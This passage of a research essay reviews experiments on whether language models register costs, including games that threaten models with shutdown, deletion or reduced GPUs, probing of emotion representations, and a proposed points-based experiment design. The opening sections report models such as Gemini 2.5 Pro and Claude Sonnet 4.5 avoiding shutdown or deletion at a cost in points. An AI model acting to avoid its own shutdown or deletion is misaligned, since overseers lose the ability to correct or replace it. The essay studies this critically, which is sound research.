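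Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted roughly a 40 percent chance of deletion in return for one extra point, but it wouldn't accept a GPU reduction of 2 out of 10. This is odd because a deleted model has no use for GPU power, so a model that cared about its ability to work should be more averse to deletion. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but it's hard to think of a consistent set of values that would lead to both choices. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking of the penalties makes more sense, since it was most reluctant to risk shutdown and deletion. We would expect that ranking from a model that wanted to keep running, but also from one trained on many stories about AI systems that resist being shut down.

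Reducing a model's GPU power might not be much of a loss even if somebody did it, since in the simplest case the model would only produce the same text more slowly.

### How many of the trade-offs were coherent?

Mikaelson and colleagues tested 48 combinations of a model and a penalty or reward. The rating had a statistically significant effect on the model's choices in 23 of them. The researchers counted a combination as coherent if the choices also changed enough, and in only one direction, as the rating rose. Five combinations met this standard, 17 showed a weak trade-off and 26 showed none.

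(The paper isn't consistent about these totals. It mentions seven models in some places and eight in others, and gives the coherent share as both 8.3 and 10.4 percent. Its text describes two cases with a sharp switch, but its tables list four, along with one gradual change. The tables cover eight models and five coherent cases, so those are the figures used here.)

The count of five may be too low because the standard is very strict. With only 50 runs at each rating, one stray answer can reverse the trend from one rating to the next. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have failed by this standard in the original pain game, since it never chose 3 at a pain of 4 but did so twice at 5. GPT-4o's choices about deletion ranged from 0 to 100 percent but still counted as a weak trade-off.

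However, the best of the five cases came from a faulty prompt. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to restricted abilities changed both strongly and gradually, but the prompt for that penalty defined its scale in terms of shutdown, with 10 as "the longest shutdown imaginable". We therefore can't tell which of the two penalties Gemini was responding to.

The 26 combinations without a trade-off are more informative than the exact number of coherent ones. A model may respond to one threat and ignore a similar one, so an experimenter can't assume that a penalty will affect a model's choices just because it sounds bad, and would have to test it on that model first.

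### The final round

A model might avoid shutdown only because it can't earn more points while it is off. Avoiding shutdown would then serve the goal in its prompt and wouldn't require any aversion to shutdown itself. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this by adding "This is the FINAL round of the game" to every prompt. If the penalties mattered only because of future points, the models should ignore them and choose 3. Two models were no longer available, so this test covered six, with only ten runs at each rating.

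Most of the models that had responded to the penalties kept responding to them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's switch points barely changed, moving from 6.6 to 7.7 for GPU power and from 1.1 to 0.7 for deletion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more cautious when it should have become less so. Its switch point fell from 3.0 to 0.9 for shutdown and from 4.6 to 2.9 for restricted abilities. Its figures for GPU power and oversight are identical in every digit, which suggests a copying error. GPT-4o's switch point for GPU power stayed at 2.3, but it became much more cautious about oversight, although oversight doesn't stop a model from earning points.

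GPT-5 was a partial exception. The paper emphasizes that GPT-5's response to restricted abilities was no longer statistically significant, but this is weak evidence of a change. The slope only moved from −0.20 to −0.16, and with a fifth as many runs, even an unchanged slope would have been borderline significant. GPT-5's response to deletion is more suggestive, because its switch point rose from 4.1 to 7.8, meaning it accepted a higher risk of deletion when there were no more rounds to play.

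These results are only weak evidence against the idea that models avoid the penalties just to earn more points later. The original prompts didn't mention any further rounds, and each run had only one choice. The models may never have expected to play again, in which case the new sentence didn't change their expectations. There was also no control sentence, such as "This is the seventh round of the game", so the change in Claude Sonnet 4.5 might be a reaction to an extra sentence with a word in capitals.

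The test also covers only points as a reason to avoid deletion. A model could want to avoid deletion so that it can keep helping users, and the end of the game wouldn't affect that motive. Protecting a goal learned in training would be more interesting than protecting a score, but the researchers would still have had no means of deleting the model.

### Tracing described pain inside a model

Choices alone don't show how a threat influences a model, so researchers have also examined what happens between the prompt and the answer. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B-it, a small open model from Google, using the pain and pleasure prompts from the original game.

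Gemma wasn't an ideal subject. It chose 3 in only 2 of 900 runs with pain, so its choices hardly depended on how bad the pain was. Its response to pleasure depended mainly on the format. It chose 2 in 486 of 500 runs with numerical ratings, but 3 in 397 of 400 runs with labels.

The researchers examined the first 16 of Gemma's 42 successive layers. They used probes on the model's internal activity to detect whether the prompt described pain or pleasure and how intense the feeling was. The probes distinguished pain from pleasure perfectly from the earliest layers. They also predicted intensity fairly well, especially from the attention outputs, which carry information from one part of the text to another. At the last token of the prompt, probes on these outputs explained up to 80 percent of the variation in numerical pain ratings and up to 83 percent for pleasure.

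These figures are inflated because the researchers scored the probes on the same prompts they had fitted them to. The two scales yield only 36 different prompts, while the activity at each point in the model consists of thousands of numbers, so a probe can separate almost any two groups of prompts.

For comparison, Bianco and Shiller tried to tell the pain prompts from the pleasure prompts by counting words. This scored 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It should have scored 1, because every pain prompt contains the word "pain" and every pleasure prompt contains "pleasure". They accept that the wording alone may explain why the probes could separate the two so early.

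Being able to read intensity at all is more interesting, because Gemma apparently had information about how bad the pain was and didn't use it when choosing in the pain game.

### Changing the representation

To test whether Gemma uses its representations of pain and pleasure, Bianco and Shiller altered its activity while it was choosing. They subtracted its average activity on the pain prompts from its average on the pleasure prompts and called the difference the valence direction, where valence means how good or bad something is. Adding this direction shifts the model's activity toward its response to the pleasure prompts, and subtracting it shifts the activity toward its response to the pain prompts.

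They measured the effect on the margin, which is the model's score for answering 2 minus its score for answering 3. If 2 and 3 are the only options, then:

probability of choosing 2 = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−margin))

The margin was normally 1.25, which gives a probability of 78 percent. The most sensitive point found was the attention output of layer 14, where a strong push towards pleasure raised the margin to 3.25, or 96 percent, and a strong push towards pain lowered it to −0.94, or 28 percent.

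The valence direction can change the model's choice, but only when researchers push the model hard along it. In the test they report in most detail, one layer later, small pushes had almost no effect. The researchers acknowledge that large pushes may put the model into a state it would never reach by reading text. The layer also matters, since the same kind of intervention had the opposite effect in layer 13.

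The main result is also odd. In the pain prompts, 3 is the painful number, so a stronger representation of pain should make the model favour 2, but pushing the model towards pain had the opposite effect. This may be because the researchers averaged over pain and pleasure prompts, since less pleasure should make 2 less attractive when it is the pleasant number. If so, the result looks more like a link between pleasure and the number 2 than a wish to avoid pain.

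Removing the valence direction had little effect on Gemma's choice, which suggests that Gemma didn't need it to choose. Removing it in layer 15 lowered the margin from 1.25 to 1.125, which changes the probability from 78 to 75 percent. Replacing all the activity at that point with the average for pain or pleasure changed nothing. Removing the direction from the attention output of layer 14, where adding it had worked best, also made no difference.

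Bianco and Shiller suggest that the information is spread across many parts of the model, so removing one copy leaves the others in place. That is possible, but the results would look the same if the valence direction normally played little part in the choice. They didn't examine the 26 layers between layer 15 and the answer.

### Representations of emotion in other models

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more capable model than Gemma. Anthropic's summary (2026) reports that representations of positive emotions are stronger for things the model prefers, and that researchers can change its preferences by altering the representations. These representations are closer to an internal valuation than anything in the Gemma study,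 because they are connected to what the model prefers.

However, the same representations also become active when the model reads about characters who have those emotions, so they seem to stand for an emotion regardless of who has it. Anthropic suggests that this comes from training a model to act like a character with human traits, which may require internal machinery that imitates human psychology.

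*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* shows even more clearly that such a representation can affect a model's answers without being about the model. This 2026 study altered emotion representations in Qwen3-VL, which can read images as well as text, while it processed pictures of people. The model's judgment of the person's emotion changed for 47 percent of the pictures, but its judgment of their gender changed for only 2 percent. Strengthening the representations of anger or fear also made the model more likely to describe a picture as dangerous.

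### Why this fits both explanations

Even if later work proved that a representation of described pain makes a model give up points, we still wouldn't know whether the model registers a loss or follows the wording. When a model reads "pain 7" and chooses 2 because of it, the words must affect the choice through something inside the model, and altering that should change the choice. This would be true whether the model dislikes pain, is imitating a person who dislikes pain, or has learned to avoid harmful options.

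A travel agent who knows that a customer hates flying will recommend the train. If we could directly weaken that belief, the agent would recommend a flight. The belief causes the recommendation, but the agent doesn't hate flying.

If the model's internal representation of intensity drives its choice, then the model isn't just reacting to the presence of the word "pain". The internal evidence also gives researchers a possible signal of loss to test. They could find the valence direction using described penalties, then lower a model's balance without announcing it and check whether its activity moves along that direction. If the activity moves only when the prompt calls the loss painful, the model is probably responding to the wording.

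A simpler test would change who is supposed to feel the pain, from the model itself in the original game to a stranger or a character in a story the model is writing. If the model gives up points just as readily in every case, it probably has a general rule about pain. If it gives up more when the pain is its own, it at least distinguishes itself from other people, though it may have learned that from human writing too. The test is relevant to *The Pain Axis* (2026), whose subtitle claims that language models represent "self-directed harm" and act on it.

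Using threats as penalties also raises an ethical problem. Mikaelson and colleagues mention that some AI welfare researchers advise against threatening models with pain or promising them rewards they will never get. The team went ahead because it considered current models very unlikely to have feelings. But a threat of pain works better as a penalty the more it matters to the model, which also makes it harder to justify.

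Restricting a model's abilities avoids much of this problem, because an experimenter can carry out the restriction and the harm is limited to the task. For example, if the model opens the box, the software could switch off its search tool for the next ten steps. If the model still has questions to look up, it loses something it needs, and it can discover this by trying to search. The experimenter could then give the same warning but leave the search tool on, and see whether the model starts to open the box more often.

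## How should an experiment set and check its price?

Points are the easiest of the five costs to control, as long as they affect what happens later in the task. The earlier search for a key in ten drawers can use points instead of steps. The drawers are now in a green chest. The model starts each round with 10 points and spends one on each drawer it opens. The round scores 1 if the model finds the key and 0 if it runs out of points first. Before opening any drawers, the model can spend points to learn why the chest is green. The prompt tells it to find the key but adds that it may spend its points however it likes.

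Each point the model spends on the fact lowers its chance of success by 10 percentage points, so a price of 3 points lowers the chance from 100 to 70 percent. The experimenter therefore knows exactly how much each price reduces the model's chance of success.

### Making the fact useless

The fact must not help with the search, and the model must be told this. The software picks the drawer at random, so the colour of the chest can't reveal where the key is. The software also withholds the fact until the round is over, when it is too late to use. The prompt states both points and adds that nobody will ask about the colour later, because a helpful model might otherwise buy the fact for a user's sake. The experimenter should make up the story behind the colour, since the model may have learned a real fact in training.

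The model may still not believe the prompt. To check, the experimenter can ask it how likely it is to find the key with 10 points if it has the fact and if it doesn't. The two answers should match. The experimenter has to ask this in separate sessions with the same prompt, because the question could influence what the model buys. In other sessions, the software can show the fact for free before the search. If the story mentions seven coats of paint and the model then tends to open drawer seven first, it is treating the fact as a clue.

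The experimenter should also make sure that the model can tell useful information from useless information. In one version of the experiment in *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026), participants were offered information about a school they had no chance of getting into. The information couldn't help them, but about 17 percent were still willing to pay for it.

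The drawer game can do something similar by selling a real clue, such as which half of the drawers holds the key, for 1 point. With 10 points, the model will find the key with or without the clue. With 5 points, the clue raises its chance from 50 to 80 percent, because the model can then open four of the five drawers that might hold the key. If a model buys the clue equally often in both cases, it probably doesn't understand what the information is for, and its purchases of the useless fact will be hard to interpret.

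### A dull purchase for comparison

Some models may buy anything they are offered. The experimenter can measure this habit by offering something of no interest, such as a second copy of the rules. The copy should be as long as the fact, cost the same and arrive at the same time, and the prompt should say what it is. If a model buys the fact in 70 percent of sessions and the copy in 60 percent, most of its buying has little to do with the fact. In the earlier equation, *V* is zero for the copy, so the fact's *V* is the difference in log-odds between the two offers.

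The two descriptions must also be equally long and equally appealing. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had three models choose hotel rooms for a user and calculated how much each feature was worth to the models. When the researchers cut a clause about breakfast and evening cocktails from the description of the hotel club, the value of club access fell by about half. When they added boats and sunsets to the description of the harbour view, the view's value roughly doubled for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than quadrupled for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The added words also made the view sound more appealing, so length alone may have a smaller effect.

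Offering the fact and the copy in separate sessions is safer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models on imaginary investments and found that adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two.

### The controls, in order

The price should start at zero, with the sentence about the price still in the prompt. This shows how the model reacts to the mere mention of a cost, as the zero rating does in the threat games. If the model refuses a free fact, higher prices won't reveal anything more. If it always accepts, the experimenter will need higher prices, because an acceptance rate of 100 percent has no finite log-odds.

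A prompt that doesn't state a price should have a placebo sentence in its place. Nabi and colleagues found that an irrelevant sentence helped the coding agents they tested at least as much as a real warning did. They recommend trying several placebos that differ in length, tone and topic. A placebo for the drawer game might be "The chest stands beside an upstairs window."

Next, the experimenter varies the stated cost and the delivered cost separately. The prompt either states a cost of 3 points or contains a placebo, and the software deducts either 3 points or nothing. This gives four versions of the game, called cells.

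The experimenter then renames the currency, perhaps calling the points "tals" and explaining that one tal opens one drawer. The numbers should change too, because a model might be drawn to a higher price if it likes large numbers. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two numbers they preferred, and the models chose the larger one 70 to 79 percent of the time. In one version of the game, opening a drawer should therefore cost 100 points, with the model starting with 1,000 and the fact costing 300. Buying the fact still means giving up three drawers, so the model should buy it as often as before.

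Reusens and colleagues ran a similar test, converting their hotel prices from Hong Kong dollars to US dollars. The models' valuations stayed broadly similar, with some exceptions. Both currencies appear often in training data, though, so an invented currency is a harder test.

The budget also has to limit what the model can do. In the drawer game, a budget of 10 points does this, but with 13 the model can spend 3 points on the fact and still open every drawer. The experimenter can check whether a budget is limiting the model by changing it when nothing is for sale. In one set of programs that Nabi and colleagues used, the model fixed 63.0 percent of the bugs when the token cap covered about one attempt, 70.8 percent when it covered two and 82.4 percent when it covered four, so the caps were clearly limiting it. A budget can also be too tight. Nabi and colleagues had to replace their original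 rule for setting caps because it would have left seven of the eleven practice tasks without enough tokens for a single attempt.

A model can't respond to an unannounced deduction until it has seen one, so each session should have three rounds, each with a different fact and a fresh 10 points. In the first two rounds, the software buys the fact for the model and then shows it the balance, which falls to 7 in cells with a deduction. The model makes its own choice in the third round, and only this choice counts. The automatic purchases may encourage the model to keep buying, but any such effect is the same in all four cells and for the dull copy.

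A stricter version hides the balance, so the model can detect the deduction only when it tries to open an eighth drawer and can't. This happens in 30 percent of rounds, because the key is in one of the first seven drawers in the other 70 percent. Only 51 percent of models would have encountered the loss after two rounds, compared with 83 percent after five.

Finally, the experimenter should try several prices, such as 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 points, because the earlier equation assumes that every extra point has the same effect on the log-odds, which may not be true. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels, and 21 clearly preferred lower prices. For ten of these, each extra dollar had about the same effect. For another ten, the effect depended more on the percentage increase, and one fitted both descriptions equally well. Several models preferred fairly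 cheap rooms to the very cheapest, perhaps because they took a higher price as a sign of quality. A model might likewise assume that an expensive fact is a good one, so the prompt should say that the software sets the price at random.

Testing several prices also helps with another problem Buchanan and Foster found. Their models ranked investments consistently, but the strength of their preferences changed with the order of the options. These changes affected choices only when a model was nearly indifferent, as it is at a switch point. It is better to estimate the switch point from prices well above and below it than to search for the price at which the model buys half the time.

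### A model that always answers B

If the model has to answer A to buy the fact and B to keep its points, it may favour one letter. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, where buying is option A in half the sessions and option B in the other half. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, point out that this can hide the bias. A model that always answers B will buy the fact in exactly half the sessions, so it looks undecided. In a test of prices, it would seem to be at its switch point whatever the fact cost.

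In July 2026, Won and colleagues gave nine models 18 dilemmas with no right answer, such as trade-offs at work. They collected about 40 one-letter answers to each dilemma, half with the options in one order and half in the other. Claude Opus 4.8 answered B every time on one dilemma, and it gave mostly the same letter in both orders on 11. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 9 dilemmas and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all 18.

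Some of these matches happen by chance. If a truly indifferent model answers 20 times in each order, it has a 41.2 percent chance of choosing mostly A, the same chance of choosing mostly B, and a 17.6 percent chance of a tie. The chance that both orders produce the same majority letter is:

2 × 0.412² ≈ 0.339

This comes to about 6 of the 18 dilemmas. The results for Opus and DeepSeek are well above that, but Sonnet's 9 could be due to chance.

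The bias depended heavily on how the researchers ran the models. Opus favoured one letter on 61 percent of dilemmas when they used Anthropic's command-line software, 39 percent when they connected to the model directly, and 22 percent when they also let it reason. For DeepSeek, the figure fell from 100 to 22 percent with reasoning. Won and colleagues say that a model's answers don't reveal its values if it always gives the same letter, but they don't claim that answers after reasoning show its true values.

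Even a partial bias toward one answer can make a price seem to matter much less than it does. Suppose that a model would buy the fact 70 percent of the time when it is free and 40 percent of the time at 3 points, but answers B regardless of the price in two-fifths of sessions. With counterbalancing, the measured rates become 62 and 44 percent, and the apparent weight on each point falls from 0.42 to 0.24.

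The experimenter should report the purchase rate separately for each order of the options and exclude models that choose mostly by position. Kireyev excluded five models because they chose the first hotel at least 88 percent of the time. For milder bias, he added a constant to the choice equation to measure the effect of being listed first.

It may be even better to replace the letters with commands, one to buy the fact and another to open a drawer. The prompt would still have to list the commands in varying order.

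Experiments should count refusals separately. With a direct connection, Opus declined to answer with a single letter in 10.3 percent of Won and colleagues' trials. Their software had also been extracting an A or B from replies that refused to choose. On one dilemma, 26 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 40 replies were refusals or hedges of this kind, and counting them as answers had made the model appear biased toward one letter when it wasn't.

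### Changing the template

A prompt template is the fixed text into which the software inserts the price and the fact. If the whole experiment uses one template, its results may depend on how that template happens to be worded. Blumer and colleagues asked models for their preferences in 50 ways that seemed to mean the same thing, and the wording clearly changed the results. Some of the differences make sense. When a prompt asked which name the model would "put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always picked the one that came first in the alphabet. Other differences had no obvious explanation.

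Ten templates with 30 sessions each are therefore better than one template with 300. The experimenter can estimate *s* and *d* for each template as well as overall. If *d* is positive in nine of the ten, the model's response to the deduction doesn't depend on the wording of one template. If *d* is large in two and near zero in eight, the average is misleading, and the experimenter should look for what those two have in common.

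The templates should also differ in setting. The search for a key could become a search for a customer's lost parcel or a missing file, with the same numbers throughout. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that paraphrasing a question significantly changed models' choices in 10 percent of comparisons, while changing the context the model was working in did so in 37 percent. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested models' patience across eight settings, some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points, while others barely changed.

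One or two templates could allow more answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offers models "equal preference" and "depends" alongside the two main options. Including "equal preference" helps distinguish a model that is indifferent from one that is biased toward the letter B.

A description can influence a model's choices even when results are stable across paraphrases. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), seven models leaned more towards risk when the prompt described outcomes as losses instead of gains, with identical probabilities. The average effect was just as large with conversational paraphrases of the prompts. The drawer game should therefore have some templates in which the model "loses 3 points" and others in which it "keeps 7". A model that consistently plays the part of a thrifty person would also give stable answers, so template tests can't replace the four cells.

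### The four cells with invented numbers

The table shows two sets of purchase rates for the third round, at a price of 3 points. All of them are invented.

| Prompt | Deduction | Model A buys | Model B buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | None | 70% | 70% |
| States 3 points | None | 40% | 65% |
| Placebo | 3 points | 70% | 45% |
| States 3 points | 3 points | 40% | 40% |

Model A responds only to the wording of the prompt. It buys less when the prompt states a price, even after two rounds without a deduction, and deductions that the prompt doesn't mention don't change how much it buys. Model B responds mainly to the deductions themselves. It buys much less after an unannounced deduction, but a stated price has little effect once earlier rounds have shown it to be false.

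An experiment that always charged the price it announced would have only the first and last rows, where the two models look the same.

To estimate the weights, we convert each rate to log-odds, *L*. A rate of 70 percent gives 0.847, 65 percent gives 0.619, 45 percent gives −0.201 and 40 percent gives −0.405. Each weight is the average effect of its cost, divided by the price:

- *s* = [(*L* neither − *L* stated only) + (*L* deducted only − *L* both)] / (2 × 3)
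- *d* = [(*L* neither − *L* deducted only) + (*L* stated only − *L* both)] / (2 × 3)

For model A, *s* is 0.418 and *d* is 0. For model B, *s* is 0.072 and *d* is 0.345. The two weights sum to about 0.418 for both models. Each point deducted multiplies model B's odds of buying by about 0.71, while each point merely stated multiplies them by about 0.93.

Comparing the fact with the dull copy then shows how much the fact itself is worth. Suppose both models buy the copy 60 percent of the time when it is free, and the costs affect both offers equally. The switch point is about 2 points for the fact (0.847 / 0.418) and about 1 point for the copy (0.405 / 0.418). So each model would give up about 1 point to satisfy its curiosity, and the other point reflects its habit of buying. For model A, even the point given up for curiosity is only a stated loss.

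A third kind of model might buy 70 percent of the time in the first three cells and 40 percent in the last. It responds to a cost only when the cost is both announced and deducted, perhaps because it doesn't attend to the balance until the prompt draws attention to it. Separate weights for the announcement and the deduction can't describe this model, so the experimenter should always check whether the announcement has the same effect with and without the deduction. In Nabi and colleagues' experiment, the effect of announcing the budget differed by only 1.5 percentage points between runs with and without a cap.

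### How many sessions?

With *n* sessions in each cell, the standard error of either weight is:

standard error = (1/6) × √(sum over the four cells of 1 / (*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)))

Here *p* is the purchase rate in a cell. For the rates above, the standard error is about 0.7/√*n*. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a weight at the usual 5 percent significance level, an experiment needs a standard error no larger than the weight divided by 2.8. Detecting model B's *d* of 0.345 therefore takes about 32 sessions per cell, or 128 in all.

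Concluding that a weight is zero takes more sessions. With 32 sessions per cell, the 95 percent interval for model A's *d* would be about ±0.24, so the model might still respond to deductions more than half as strongly as it responds to the wording. With 300 per cell, the interval would shrink to ±0.08. Testing one price would then take 1,200 sessions for the fact and another 1,200 for the copy. Small weights take the most sessions to detect, and model B's *s* of 0.072 would require about 725 per cell.

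These figures are for independent sessions, so each session should contribute only one choice. Using the same facts and templates in all four cells can make the estimates more precise, because differences between easy and hard cases cancel out. Nabi and colleagues reused their programs this way, and the interval for their main comparison was ±3.5 percentage points. With the same number of independent runs, it would have been nearly ±6.

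### An exchange-rate test

If two costs both matter to a model, it should be able to trade one for the other. Suppose the drawer game also includes a second job, such as writing a report under a binding token cap. In some sessions the model gives up points for the fact, and in others the software deducts tokens from the model's allowance for the report. After subtracting what the model would give up for the dull copy, the experimenter finds that the fact is worth 3 points or 500 tokens. The experimenter then stops offering the fact and asks how many points the model would give up to keep 500 tokens, which should be about 3.

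The test uses ratios, which makes it fairer to models that answer inconsistently. A model that chooses very consistently has large weights on everything, but dividing one weight by another cancels this effect. Kireyev used the same idea and estimated that an extra point on a ten-point review scale was worth $107 to GPT-5.4 and $500 to the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano.

The prediction is only approximate. If the price in points and the price in tokens each have a standard error of 15 percent, the standard error of their ratio is about 21 percent. Any exchange rate between about 1.8 and 4.2 points would then fit the prediction, even before we count the error in the trade itself.

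Success would suggest that the model weighs both costs on a common scale, since a model that only followed the wording would respond consistently to three different descriptions only by coincidence. The model could still be judging both costs by the goal in its prompt. It may have worked out that losing 3 points hurts the search about as much as losing 500 tokens hurts the report. That would count as registering a cost, but it wouldn't show that the model values points or tokens for themselves.

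To check whether the number 3 itself affects the model's choice, the experimenter can double both the points the model starts with and the points charged for each drawer. The fact and the 500 tokens should then each be worth 6 points. If the model still switches at 3, it is responding to the number and not to what the points do.

Suppose instead that the model would give up 9 of its 10 points to keep 500 tokens. Then at least one of the three prices does not measure what it seems to. The model may be misjudging how many tokens it needs, it may have a habit of brevity that applies to the report but not to the fact, or it may be drawn to the larger number. Before concluding that one of the costs is unreal, the experimenter should repeat the trade with tokens counted in hundreds and with the options in the other order.

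A model that fails this test may pass an easier one, which checks whether it ranks several facts the same way in points and in tokens. If it would give up more points for the story behind the chest's colour than for the name of its maker, it should also give up more tokens for the story. Since Buchanan and Foster found that rankings are steadier than strengths of preference, I expect many models to rank facts consistently but give inconsistent exchange rates. With such a model, an experimenter could compare facts within one currency but shouldn't quote a general price for curiosity.

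Stipulated penalties can enter this test only as words. The other four currencies can all impose a real loss, but each needs different precautions.

| Currency | What the model loses | Can it observe the loss? | Does the loss depend on an instructed goal? | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The chance to finish a task under a binding cap. Without a cap, only the customer pays | Yes, if the software shows a count. Models estimate their own use badly | Usually, unless training left a wider aversion to using tokens | A trained habit of writing briefly |
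| Context space | Text it needs later, and sometimes a little accuracy | Often not, because the evidence disappears with the text | Yes, it must want to answer a later question | Ignoring the document because it is off topic |
| Points | Whatever the points would have bought, which may be nothing | Yes, if it can see its balance or runs out | Usually, though some models collect points without being told to | An instruction to score highly also forbids buying |
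| Later completion | Steps it needs before a limit. A pause alone takes nothing | It can count steps, but needs a clock or timestamps to notice a pause | Usually, unless it cares about a user who is waiting | Urgent wording, and the tokens and space that extra steps use |
| Stipulated penalty | Nothing | No, because nothing happens | No, the threat can work without one | Safety training and imitation of people, which respond to the words |
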